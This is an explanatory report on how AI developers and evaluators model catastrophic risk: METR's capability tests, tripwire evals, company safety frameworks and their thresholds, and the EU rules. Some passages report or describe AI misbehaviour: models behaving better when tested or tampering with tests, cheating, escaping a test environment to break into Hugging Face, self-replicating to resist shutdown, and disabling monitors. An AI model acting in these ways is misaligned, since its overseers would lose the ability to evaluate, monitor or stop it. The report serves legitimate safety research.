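The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter a developer's wish to believe it was safe. People with that aim will tend to find routes to harm, including far-fetched ones. The reviewers also had little information about how Google uses and oversees its models. They had to draw their own diagram of the system, and they could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Safeguards they didn't know about might block some of the routes they found.

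Even so, the central objection doesn't depend on those details, because one route that needs neither ability is enough to refute the broad claim. The reviewers described several such routes.

The reviewers of the safety case advise future reviewers to each work out routes to harm alone, before reading the developer's analysis or discussing it with each other. The car experiment supports this advice, because people who start from someone else's fault tree tend not to notice what it leaves out. These reviewers had read the safety case before they began their own list, so they may have missed routes too.

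### The methods side by side

In the table below, an asterisk marks a cell that rests on argument alone. The other cells in the last two columns have some supporting evidence, such as an experiment, a real incident or a set of expert estimates.

| Method | Starting point | Precursor states found in published uses | Documented blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | A catastrophe | Escape from containment, failed safety measures* | Missing branches, which readers seldom notice |
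| Attack tree or chain | An attacker's goal | The hardest stage of an attack, unskilled attackers with AI help | Harm without an attacker* |
| Pre-mortem | A plan that has failed | Surprises in a torpedo project, very little on AI catastrophe | Causes within people's own control |
| RAND's extinction study | The death of every human | An AI that no longer needs people* | Permanent loss of control long before any deaths* |
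| Event tree or single pathway | A hazard or first event | AI gradually displacing human labour* | Causes of the first event* |
| Narrative | The present | Secrecy, theft, a loophole in a testing agreement* | Surprises that are each unlikely* |
| Crisis game | The present, with rival players | Agreements that don't last | Dangers outside the game's rules* |
| Bow-tie | One event in the middle | Too few barriers against misuse* | Causes that affect both sides of the diagram* |
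| STPA | Losses, and who controls what | Intervention that comes too late* | Situations where nobody is in charge* |

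## From threat model to capability test

An evaluator with a list of precursor states still has to turn it into tests. METR, which began as the Alignment Research Center team that tested GPT-4 before its release, does this by working backward from the harm. Its co-founder Beth Barnes explained the method in a 2024 interview with Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*.

Barnes wants to know whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly. So METR builds a chain from the catastrophe to something it can measure:

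1. **A story.** The evaluators describe how something very bad might happen.
2. **Activities.** They work out what the model would have to do for the story to come true.
3. **A long task.** They turn those activities into a realistic task that a model can safely attempt more than once. It might take weeks and cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars to run.
4. **Many shorter tasks.** These are cheaper, and with more of them a single lucky or unlucky attempt matters less.
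5. **A cheap measurement.** The evaluators try to isolate the hardest steps. They might show a model one decision from a longer task and check whether it recognises the right next move.

The first two steps resemble the building of a fault tree. Each later step swaps a realistic test for a more practical one.

### What each link loses

One of METR's main examples was autonomous replication, in which an AI obtains computing power, runs copies of itself there and carries on without human help. Barnes chose it because she was looking for the earliest way models could do great damage, not the most likely catastrophe. An AI with its own resources, its own notes and copies that can communicate could be destructive at a lower level of ability than one kept under tight limits. If a model can't do much harm even with that freedom, evaluators have less reason to worry about it under tighter limits.

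This choice of scenario leaves out harm that an AI can cause without acting independently. For example, Google DeepMind's reviewers imagined an outage that happened because a coding assistant changed some settings and a colleague approved the changes.

Evaluators have to know the subject to list the activities. METR left chemical, biological and nuclear weapons mostly to groups with more expertise. AI research suited METR better because, as Filan pointed out, the people who understand the activity also understand the models.

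More is lost when evaluators turn activities into tasks. They can't let a model commit crimes, so they have to replace anything illegal with a harmless substitute. Tests that involve people are slow and can't be restarted from the same state. A model may also hold back on a task that looks harmful, so its score understates its ability. Tasks can also break in ways their designers didn't expect. Barnes gives the example of a task that works on a researcher's laptop but is impossible for the model, because the model's code runs in a data centre and is blocked as a bot.

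Even a sound task can give a misleading score. An Anthropic research engineer scored zero on one of these tasks after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that didn't work. Averaging over many short tasks reduces the effect of this kind of bad luck, but short tasks give errors less time to accumulate. In the simplest model Barnes mentions, an AI has some chance of failing at each step. If that chance is 1%, it finishes a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. An AI that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better. Evaluators therefore also need to know whether it repairs errors faster than it makes them, and they can learn little about that from a 10-step task.

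### Whole tasks and full marks

Barnes preferred that METR test whole tasks rather than go straight to single abilities, because it is hard to know which ability is holding a model back. She would like a quick test of the missing ability, but she wants evaluators to identify that ability from a realistic task first. Otherwise they may spend years tracking an ability that has little to do with the danger.

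Models also tend to get nearly full marks on tests that are easy to build while the real task is still beyond them. Barnes thinks this happens because people build benchmarks from questions they can collect online or get workers to label quickly, which tend to be easy for models. Models also have different strengths from people, so a medical exam is a fairly good guide to how good a doctor a student will be, but a much worse guide to how well a model would do the same job.

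Models have also been reaching the top of METR's own tests. Its 2024 task collection included tasks that take experienced people a week, and METR thought it "fairly unlikely" that models would reach the top prematurely. In January 2026, METR expanded the later collection that it uses for its main measurements (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). By the end of that winter, models had nearly reached the top of the expanded version too, according to *Progress Report December* (2026).

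METR conceded that the tasks in the 2024 collection were "not that closely tied to particular threat models" and measured something more like general professional skill in engineering and research.

### Getting the model to do its best

A low score is reassuring only if the model could not have scored higher. Evaluators can improve a score by finding better instructions and tools for the model, but they may end up supplying the answer themselves. METR's solution is to split the tasks. With 50 tasks, for example, evaluators could use 10 to find out what helps the model most, then test it on the other 40 without adjusting anything further.

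METR couldn't do this properly with GPT-4, partly because it had no way to train the model further, so it used a rougher method. GPT-4 was bad at using websites, but Barnes expected someone to fix that soon, so a person acted as the web browser, describing pages and clicking on whatever the model chose. This let METR check whether browsing was the only obstacle, and it wasn't. Each time the evaluators helped the model past one problem, it failed at another. A model that fails even with help is probably some way from succeeding alone, so testing with help adds a margin of safety.

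Neither method deals well with a model that underperforms on purpose. Barnes thought this implausible for the models of 2024. By early 2026, METR had found that AI systems typically detect when people are testing them and behave better as a result. METR had also begun to study whether they could tamper with tests of their abilities.

### METR's replication threat model

In November 2024 METR published a fuller threat model of what it now calls rogue replication. This wasn't why METR came to emphasise AI research, since Barnes had already told Filan that this was a main focus. A year later, in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR still treated replication as one of two precursors to a takeover by AI. The report defines it as the ability to acquire and keep the resources an AI needs to run independently of people, and to prevent people from shutting those resources down. The other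 precursor is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or sets off very rapid progress in some other way. METR thought the risk of takeover was probably low if AI lacked the abilities for both, though other routes might exist.

METR judged both precursors mainly from the same general software tasks. It gave the model 170 of them and estimated its time horizon at a 50% success rate as 2 hours 42 minutes of human work, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to nearly 6 hours. Using aggressive assumptions, METR then projected that the horizon would reach about 13½ hours by April 2026. It considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for either precursor.

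Doubtful results made little difference to this conclusion. The horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven faulty tasks, and to 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted successes the model had achieved by cheating. But METR also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, including one that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities.

The weakest step is from time horizon to replication. METR argued that an AI trying to avoid police and fraud investigators would have to be far more reliable than METR's tests require, and that models usually do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many hours would be enough for replication. SaferAI's cyber risk models have a similar gap between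 benchmark results and harm, which SaferAI fills with expert estimates.

The argument about AI research is more rigorous. In at least some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code probably takes more than 10% of the time a person would need to write it. Even if the AI wrote the code instantly, coding in those areas would be less than ten times as fast.

### Tripwires and limit evals

Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) offers another way to keep cheap tests relevant to the danger. A tripwire capability is one that should trigger strong and possibly costly safeguards, and a delay in developing or releasing the model if those safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and is married to Anthropic's president. METR staff commented on his draft.

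He looked for capabilities that meet five conditions:

- A plausible threat model connects the capability to harm.
- The safeguards would be hard to put in place. If they were easy, companies could simply adopt them now.
- Without safeguards, there would be a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a test.
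- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

His six candidates include helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, raising a modest state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services, making professional persuasion far cheaper, and automating AI research.

The third condition involves some forward reasoning. Karnofsky asks how people would respond once a capability appeared, and sets aside dangers they could adapt to in time. For example, if AI made fraud easier, banks might improve their detection after the first cases, before losses became enormous.

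For each tripwire, he sketches a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that evaluators could in principle run within about a year. Evaluators might test help for novices by having a model guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as the dangerous one. They might test persuasion by having specialists use AI to try to change volunteers' voting plans at a lower cost than existing methods.

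Limit evals are too slow and expensive for regular use, so evaluators would also design cheaper tests. A cheaper test should measure something a model needs to pass the limit eval, so that a model that fails it would also fail the limit eval. Suppose a warehouse owner wants to know whether the night guard could cope with a fire. The limit eval would be a full drill in the dark, with smoke, and a cheaper test would be to have the guard turn the valve on a quiet afternoon. A guard who can't turn it would fail the drill, though being able to turn it doesn't guarantee a pass.

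Passing the easier test therefore shows little. Even a model that passes the limit eval might be harmless in the real world. But evaluators would have no harder test left to run, and Karnofsky argues that companies should then act as though the dangerous capability may well be present.

This reasoning fails if a model can do the harmful task without being able to pass a test that any human expert would pass. Barnes's exam example concerns the reverse, models that pass a test but can't do the job. The first case is more dangerous because it gives false reassurance, whereas a benchmark that saturates early can cause a false alarm.

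Karnofsky presented his list as a starting point, based on conversations with experts and rough estimates of damage. He noted that none of the threat models behind it had yet been written up in an in-depth public report.

### How far an actor still has to go

Several of Karnofsky's tripwires specify who would use the AI, such as a novice or a state with moderate resources. The user is also central to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an August 2026 article by Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

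Musheno pictures a harmful outcome as a gate that an actor reaches by ladder. The height of the gate represents how hard the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be. The rungs are resources such as expertise, money, materials and staff. A state laboratory already has many of them, while a novice has very few. AI can add some of the missing rungs, including advice and computer code, but it can't supply enriched uranium or an audience that trusts the speaker.

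Musheno wants evaluators to name the outcome and the actor, identify the bottleneck that AI eases, and measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. They should also record which obstacles remain and whether the same ability helps defenders. This is close to existing American government guidance, which calls for assessing how much risk a model adds beyond that of the tools people already have.

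Two biology studies that Musheno cites show why the remaining obstacles matter. In one, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 people, mid-2025 AI models had no significant effect on whether participants completed a multi-stage procedure. An evaluator who relied on the written test would have overestimated how much closer AI brought a novice to being able to do the work. The laboratory trial could still have missed a moderate effect, and newer models may help more.

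An attacker who lacks one input to an AND gate can't carry out the attack, however many of the other inputs AI supplies. The ladder is misleading in this respect, because a climber can step over a missing rung.

### What forward reasoning has added

Tests of AI research ability draw on forward reasoning more than other capability tests do. Barnes called it a "type error" to treat automated AI research as a threat model, because faster research is not itself the harm. But once models can speed up AI research substantially, other dangerous abilities could follow quickly, as they do in *AI 2027*. Someone who stole such a model could also catch up fast. Karnofsky included AI research among his tripwires for similar reasons.

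Barnes treats these tests as part of a buffer between the capability level that triggers a warning and the level that is dangerous. Evaluators can define the dangerous level and subtract a margin, or they can use the hardest test they are confident a model would pass before becoming dangerous, and replace it with harder tests as they learn more.

Either way, it helps to have a scale for tracking how close models are to the threshold, and a step should mean as much near the bottom of the scale as near the top. In 2024, Barnes considered the lack of such a scale the biggest obstacle and suggested that the time a task takes a person might provide one.

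METR's time horizons, introduced in 2025, are an attempt at this. They have doubled about every seven months over the longer run and every four months more recently. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends the trend to a dangerous level has to allow for this difference.

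Scenario writers have used these measurements, for example in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. There is less evidence that scenarios have shaped the tests. One METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's timelines model, but that is another forecast rather than a capability test.

Evaluators can also measure whether AI speeds up real work. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced software developers down. METR's later data suggest that newer tools speed developers up, but the trial has become unreliable because some developers refused to take part, or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up. This excludes the work where AI helps most, so the raw results probably understate the speedup.

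The estimate of Anthropic's speed-up that shortened the *AI 2027* authors' forecasts comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

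Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure. METR had added longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

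Evaluators can also reason forward from something a model has already done. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking a cybersecurity test had left their isolated environment, broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and obtained information there that helped them cheat. That September, METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee about the incident and how to anticipate others (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The hearing is evidence that the incident drew political attention, but not that it changed any test.

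METR's own work provides better evidence of influence. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) set out plans to track models' unintended behaviour systematically and to assess whole companies instead of single models. METR published the first such assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in May 2026. It examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to operate without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could do so on a small scale, but could not make such an operation highly robust. According to its *Progress Report March* (2026), METR judged motive from incidents drawn from public reports, the companies and its own tests, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour.

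## Catastrophic outcomes and thresholds in company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company uses the framework to set thresholds and state what it will do when a model reaches one, so this is where a threat model can most directly affect a release. Twelve companies have published frameworks that they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

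Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version came out in April 2026, has the clearest backward method among these frameworks. Meta first lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. For each outcome, it identifies "threat scenarios", or paths that might be enough to cause it. It then identifies the capabilities and tendencies that would let a model contribute to each scenario, and tests for them. It rates the model's risk before safeguards as "critical", "high", or "moderate or lower".

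Meta starts from outcomes because they change less than capabilities do. A list of dangerous skills goes out of date as models improve, but in ten years people will still want to prevent mass casualties. In the first version of its framework (Meta, 2025), Meta also wanted to avoid treating a model as dangerous just because it had a particular skill. Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that a capability score doesn't measure risk.

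### One outcome from start to finish

One of Meta's three cyber outcomes concerns software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Meta gives these steps:

1. **Outcome:** AI automatically finds serious unknown flaws in popular software and reliably exploits them, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.
2. **Threat scenario:** The flaws would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, on average, and AI does the work for much less time or money than anyone could without it.
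3. **Enabling capability:** The model can reliably find and exploit flaws in large, real programs.
4. **First tests:** The model attempts simple hacking puzzles, with ten tries at each. If it scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower.
5. **Harder tests:** If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back the deployment until it has tested the model on realistic code.
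6. **Threshold:** The high rating stands if, for example, testers produce an agent that exploits a critical flaw in a popular real program.

Meta wants its first tests to err on the side of caution. If a model has a 13% chance of solving a puzzle on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. A model that usually fails can therefore still trigger the harder tests.

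The threshold leaves out part of the scenario. The scenario compares AI with human experts on effort and cost, but the example in the last step mentions neither, although Meta says it may take costs into account. The link back to the outcome depends on the words "critical" and "popular", which Meta defines to mean that exploiting the flaw would plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss. People have to judge this without a test. Meta also puts no figure on "significant", whereas Karnofsky and the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case both give figures in billions of dollars.

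Some of Meta's outcomes are not strictly end states. One is the spread of known chemical or biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill, which is a precursor to an attack. The 2025 version had more such outcomes, including an automated break-in at a well-protected company. That description did not mention casualties or losses, but Meta has since added references to both.

Meta doesn't publish the full steps of its scenarios or all the capabilities they require, because it is still working out how to balance openness against security. This is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders can't check whether the scenarios miss any routes to catastrophe.

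### What the four criteria leave out

An outcome has to meet four criteria before Meta includes it:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and at least one scenario on that path that it can simulate.
- **Catastrophic:** The harm would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
- **Net new:** Nobody could bring about the outcome as described, at that scale or cost or with those attackers, using existing tools but no general-purpose AI.
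- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** Once the outcome occurs, people feel its effects immediately, or nothing feasible can prevent them.

Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms fail this test because they unfold gradually or because people can partly repair them. It says that safety processes outside the framework deal with those harms.

This can exclude Chin's path to gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces human labour. There may be no moment at which the outcome "occurs", and a government could still step in at each stage, so each stage looks remediable even if the whole process is not. The "or" in the fourth criterion allows for a slow harm that becomes permanent, but someone would have to show in advance that no remedy would work.

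One practical argument for the exclusion is that a company can respond to a test result by holding back a model, but testing one model reveals little about how a whole economy will change over ten years. However, the exclusion means that a "moderate or lower" rating provides no evidence about gradual harms.

The first criterion excludes any outcome, however dangerous, if testers can't simulate any scenario leading to it. Meta keeps a separate list of outcomes that it considers worth investigating but can't yet test well. One is AI that controls physical machines, such as swarms of drones. A possible early test would be to have a model land a simulated drone on a particular piece of furniture, starting from down the street. The list also includes nuclear and radiological risks. For nuclear weapons, Meta considers access to materials a bigger obstacle than expert knowledge.

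Meta changed the third criterion in 2026. The 2025 version compared an outcome with what people could do using "existing tools and resources". Once anyone had released an AI model that made an attack easy, that model could count as an existing tool, and the attack would no longer be new. The 2026 version closes this gap by excluding general-purpose AI from the comparison.

### Loss of control without a final catastrophe

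Meta added loss of control to the framework in 2026, and there it doesn't start from a catastrophe. Its researchers found that many paths to losing control pass through the failure of the same few controls, so Meta treats those failures as its outcomes. It has chosen two:

- **People can no longer evaluate an AI's safety before deployment.** AI might speed up development until new abilities appear faster than the company can test them, or models might behave differently in tests than in use.
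- **People can no longer monitor what an AI does in operation.** The AI might disable its monitors, or adjust its behaviour so that they don't notice anything wrong.

Meta argues that nobody can foresee many of the final harms, or when they would occur, but that it can identify its current controls and test whether a model could defeat them. This approach also fits the Existential Risk Observatory's argument that people would lose control long before anyone died, because Meta is looking for the loss of control.

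In Kaplan's terms, Meta has picked a "middle state" and drawn only the tree leading into it. It does not trace what would happen after a control failed, but assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, since an AI that no longer performs as intended is unlikely to keep behaving well by chance. But a company that could no longer evaluate its models might stop deploying new ones until it had better tests. Without the forward half of the analysis, Meta can't say how often a failed control would lead to catastrophic harm, which failure would be worse, or what might still prevent the harm.

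The method also misses paths that bypass both controls. Meta is studying two more controls, people's capacity to oversee AI and the ability to contain it, but has no thresholds for them yet. The oversight control would cover the gradual over-reliance that both Google DeepMind's reviewers and Carlucci and colleagues described. Meta expects to need new kinds of evaluation for that control, including monitoring how its own staff use AI.

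For the two controls it does cover, Meta again tests in two stages. One first-stage test is whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. Judging by METR's time horizons, leading models have probably reached that level. The second stage includes testing whether a model can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, or whether AI progress is substantially faster than in the past.

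Meta would judge whether progress has sped up by checking whether models reach the top of new benchmarks within six months of publication. This would have to happen in several areas, with at least two recent benchmarks in each over 18 months. But Barnes pointed out that people tend to build benchmarks that are easy for models, so a run of easy benchmarks could look like faster progress.

Meta measures a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, because a model that could deceive its monitors may not be inclined to. Its example thresholds are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment.

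### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

In 2025, Meta reserved its critical rating for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. This standard is odd when several companies have similar models. If two models could each enable the same scenario, neither would uniquely enable it, so neither would be rated critical, though both would be dangerous.

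The 2026 version mostly uses "substantially contribute", which means the model is a material factor in the outcome. Both heaters would probably count under this wording. But "material" is vaguer than "would not occur without", and Meta gives no general measure of it.

| Rating | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and safeguards can't reduce the risk enough: *stop development* | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and safeguards can't reduce the risk enough: *develop with mitigations* |
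| High | The model helps significantly but doesn't enable a scenario: *do not release* | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: *deploy with mitigations* |
| Moderate | The model doesn't help significantly: *release* | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario: *deploy* |

More models could now reach the critical rating, but the responses sound much weaker. The rules have changed less than the labels, since under both versions Meta has to hold a critical model until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate, and can then proceed.

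The old version was looser in one respect. If a model reached the critical threshold, Meta would look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a scenario for that barrier to the framework, and the model could move down to high. This followed from how Meta used scenarios in 2025, when each described one essential part of a path, so a model that couldn't carry out that part couldn't cause the outcome. Google DeepMind's safety case uses similar reasoning and has the same weakness, since the reasoning fails if another route avoids the "essential" part. Meta now tries to simulate whole paths instead.

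Meta promises to justify its changes in a log at the end of the framework. The log lists the new wording and responses but includes no reason for replacing "stop".

### The Frontier Model Forum's cyber guidance

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests that backward reasoning is common practice, describing threat modelling as typically starting from the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. Companies can identify these outcomes by studying past attacks, consulting experts or holding workshops. According to the guidance, they should then write scenarios that specify the attacker, methods, stages and damage, and look for the stages where AI would help most.

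The guidance also includes some forward reasoning. Companies can hold scenario-planning workshops on how new AI capabilities might lead to new forms of attack, or run tabletop exercises. The guidance recommends that they keep updating their threat models as attackers try new methods.

The Frontier Model Forum compares four kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
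| Compute | Computing power used in training | More computing power doesn't always mean more risk |
| Capability | What a model can do | Tests may not measure the abilities most closely linked to harm |
| Outcome | How much a model contributes to a specific threat scenario | Realistic, comprehensive scenarios are hard to write and test |
| Risk | Likelihood or severity of harm | Nobody can estimate future risks reliably |

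Capability thresholds are the most common type. In the Forum's list of members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026, only Meta's are outcome thresholds. Across companies, the thresholds mostly concern either AI that helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or AI that carries out whole attacks by itself.

This leaves a gap that a backward analysis should have exposed. An analyst who started from the most destructive cyberattack and listed who could carry it out would put highly skilled, well-funded groups near the top. The Forum acknowledges that these groups may be able to do the most harm, yet frameworks generally don't discuss how such groups might use AI. It is also unclear how to count many small increases in danger, as when AI makes thousands of novices slightly more effective.

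The Forum's guidance also links scenarios to tests less closely than Meta's method does. The Forum only asks companies to "consider" mapping threat models to evaluations, and its example of a benchmark for this purpose is SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair rather than attacks.

### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The label "capability threshold" describes how a company words its threshold, not necessarily how it derived it. Google works backward much as Meta does. It analyses the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines each "critical capability level" as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need. This resembles a minimal cut set, but it includes only what the model has to supply and omits the attacker, the materials and the failed defences.

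Some levels are still defined partly by harm. A model reaches Google's level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if, in Google's reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. A skills test isn't enough to determine this, because someone also has to estimate how much harm the help would add. Google's published definitions don't describe the individual scenarios.

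Google's two levels for AI research rely more on forward reasoning. A model reaches one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other when it can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google is concerned that someone with such a model could soon reach other dangerous capabilities.

Forecasts also affect when Google acts. It sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level to warn that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. Meta similarly predicts a new model's abilities from comparable models and investigates if the results differ from the prediction.

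The problem with "uniquely enable" also arises when Google decides how much risk to accept. Google may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, in which case releasing its own model adds little risk. That may be true of each release, but two companies could each cite the other's model to justify releasing their own. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

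OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines its thresholds as capabilities at two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too. OpenAI considers harm earlier, when it chooses which areas to track. According to Stelling and colleagues, its criteria for including a risk are nearly the same as Meta's, but OpenAI also requires the risk to be measurable.

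In 2026 a model reached the upper level for the first time. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

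The threshold led OpenAI to require stronger safeguards for Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring had an overhead of about 20% of computing power and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. An unplanned incident and an unexpectedly capable model can therefore change a company's rules as well as its tests.

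OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to laws such as the EU's AI Act. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so readers have to check which definition applies.

In the Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 listing, Anthropic's cyber threshold was also a capability, namely greatly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Anthropic released version 3 of its policy the following month and has since let METR review parts of its risk reporting.

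| Company | Where its thresholds come from | How it states them | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Listed outcomes, or failures of controls | Contribution to a threat scenario | Outcomes, short scenarios, example capabilities and some test scores |
| Google | Main foreseeable paths to severe harm | Capability levels, some of which mention harm | Definitions of levels and the assessment process |
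| OpenAI | Capabilities in areas chosen partly for severe harm | Capability levels | Definitions of levels, and Astra's rating |
| Anthropic | Capabilities, as of January 2026 | Capability levels | Risk reports, with an outside review and redactions |

None of the four companies derives its thresholds mainly from a forecast or forward scenario. All four have conditions for halting development, as do four of the other eight companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

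### How the frameworks scored on risk modelling

In an assessment at SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria for risk modelling included published threat scenarios or causal paths, a commitment to update the risk models with what testers find, and estimates of probability and severity that a company could use to prioritise risks.

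Meta scored highest on risk modelling with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%. The other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. On the assessors' scale, 25% means a company has partly addressed a criterion, and 50% means it has done so moderately well. No company published estimates of probability or severity for its risk models, and none scored above 10% on updating those models with testers' findings.

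All twelve also scored 10% or less on looking for entirely new kinds of risk. This matters especially for a backward method, which can't be used to find the path to an outcome nobody has listed. Meta's score may be a little harsh, since the 2025 version of its framework mentions workshops to identify new catastrophic outcomes, but the assessors were looking for open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected dangers.

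A clear threat model did not guarantee a high overall score. Meta came fourth with 21%, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and G42 (24%), an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. The median was 18%. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, because it also considered what companies do outside their frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written. They did not assess whether companies followed it or whether their methods were good, so a company could score well for having a threshold that was far too high. They took their standard from industries with decades of practice, which may partly explain the low scores. They assessed the 2025 version of Meta's framework and an Anthropic policy that version 3 has replaced. Meta's new version adds numerical test scores and names the executives responsible for decisions,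 but still gives no probability for any scenario.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the European Union can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Under the Code, they have to develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, then model how the risk could arise, using methods that are at least "state of the art". They also have to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in either words or numbers.

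The Code calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, and lets companies decide what is appropriate. It doesn't specify a modelling method or whether to work backward or forward, so Meta's outcomes, a bow-tie diagram and SaferAI's attack chains could all plausibly qualify. This flexibility lets companies adopt better methods as they appear, but a regulator who thinks a company's analysis is too thin has no agreed standard to compare it with.

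Signatories submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so officials may see more than the public does. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to act when a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe has more room to dispute a violation than one that promises to act at a given score on a named test.
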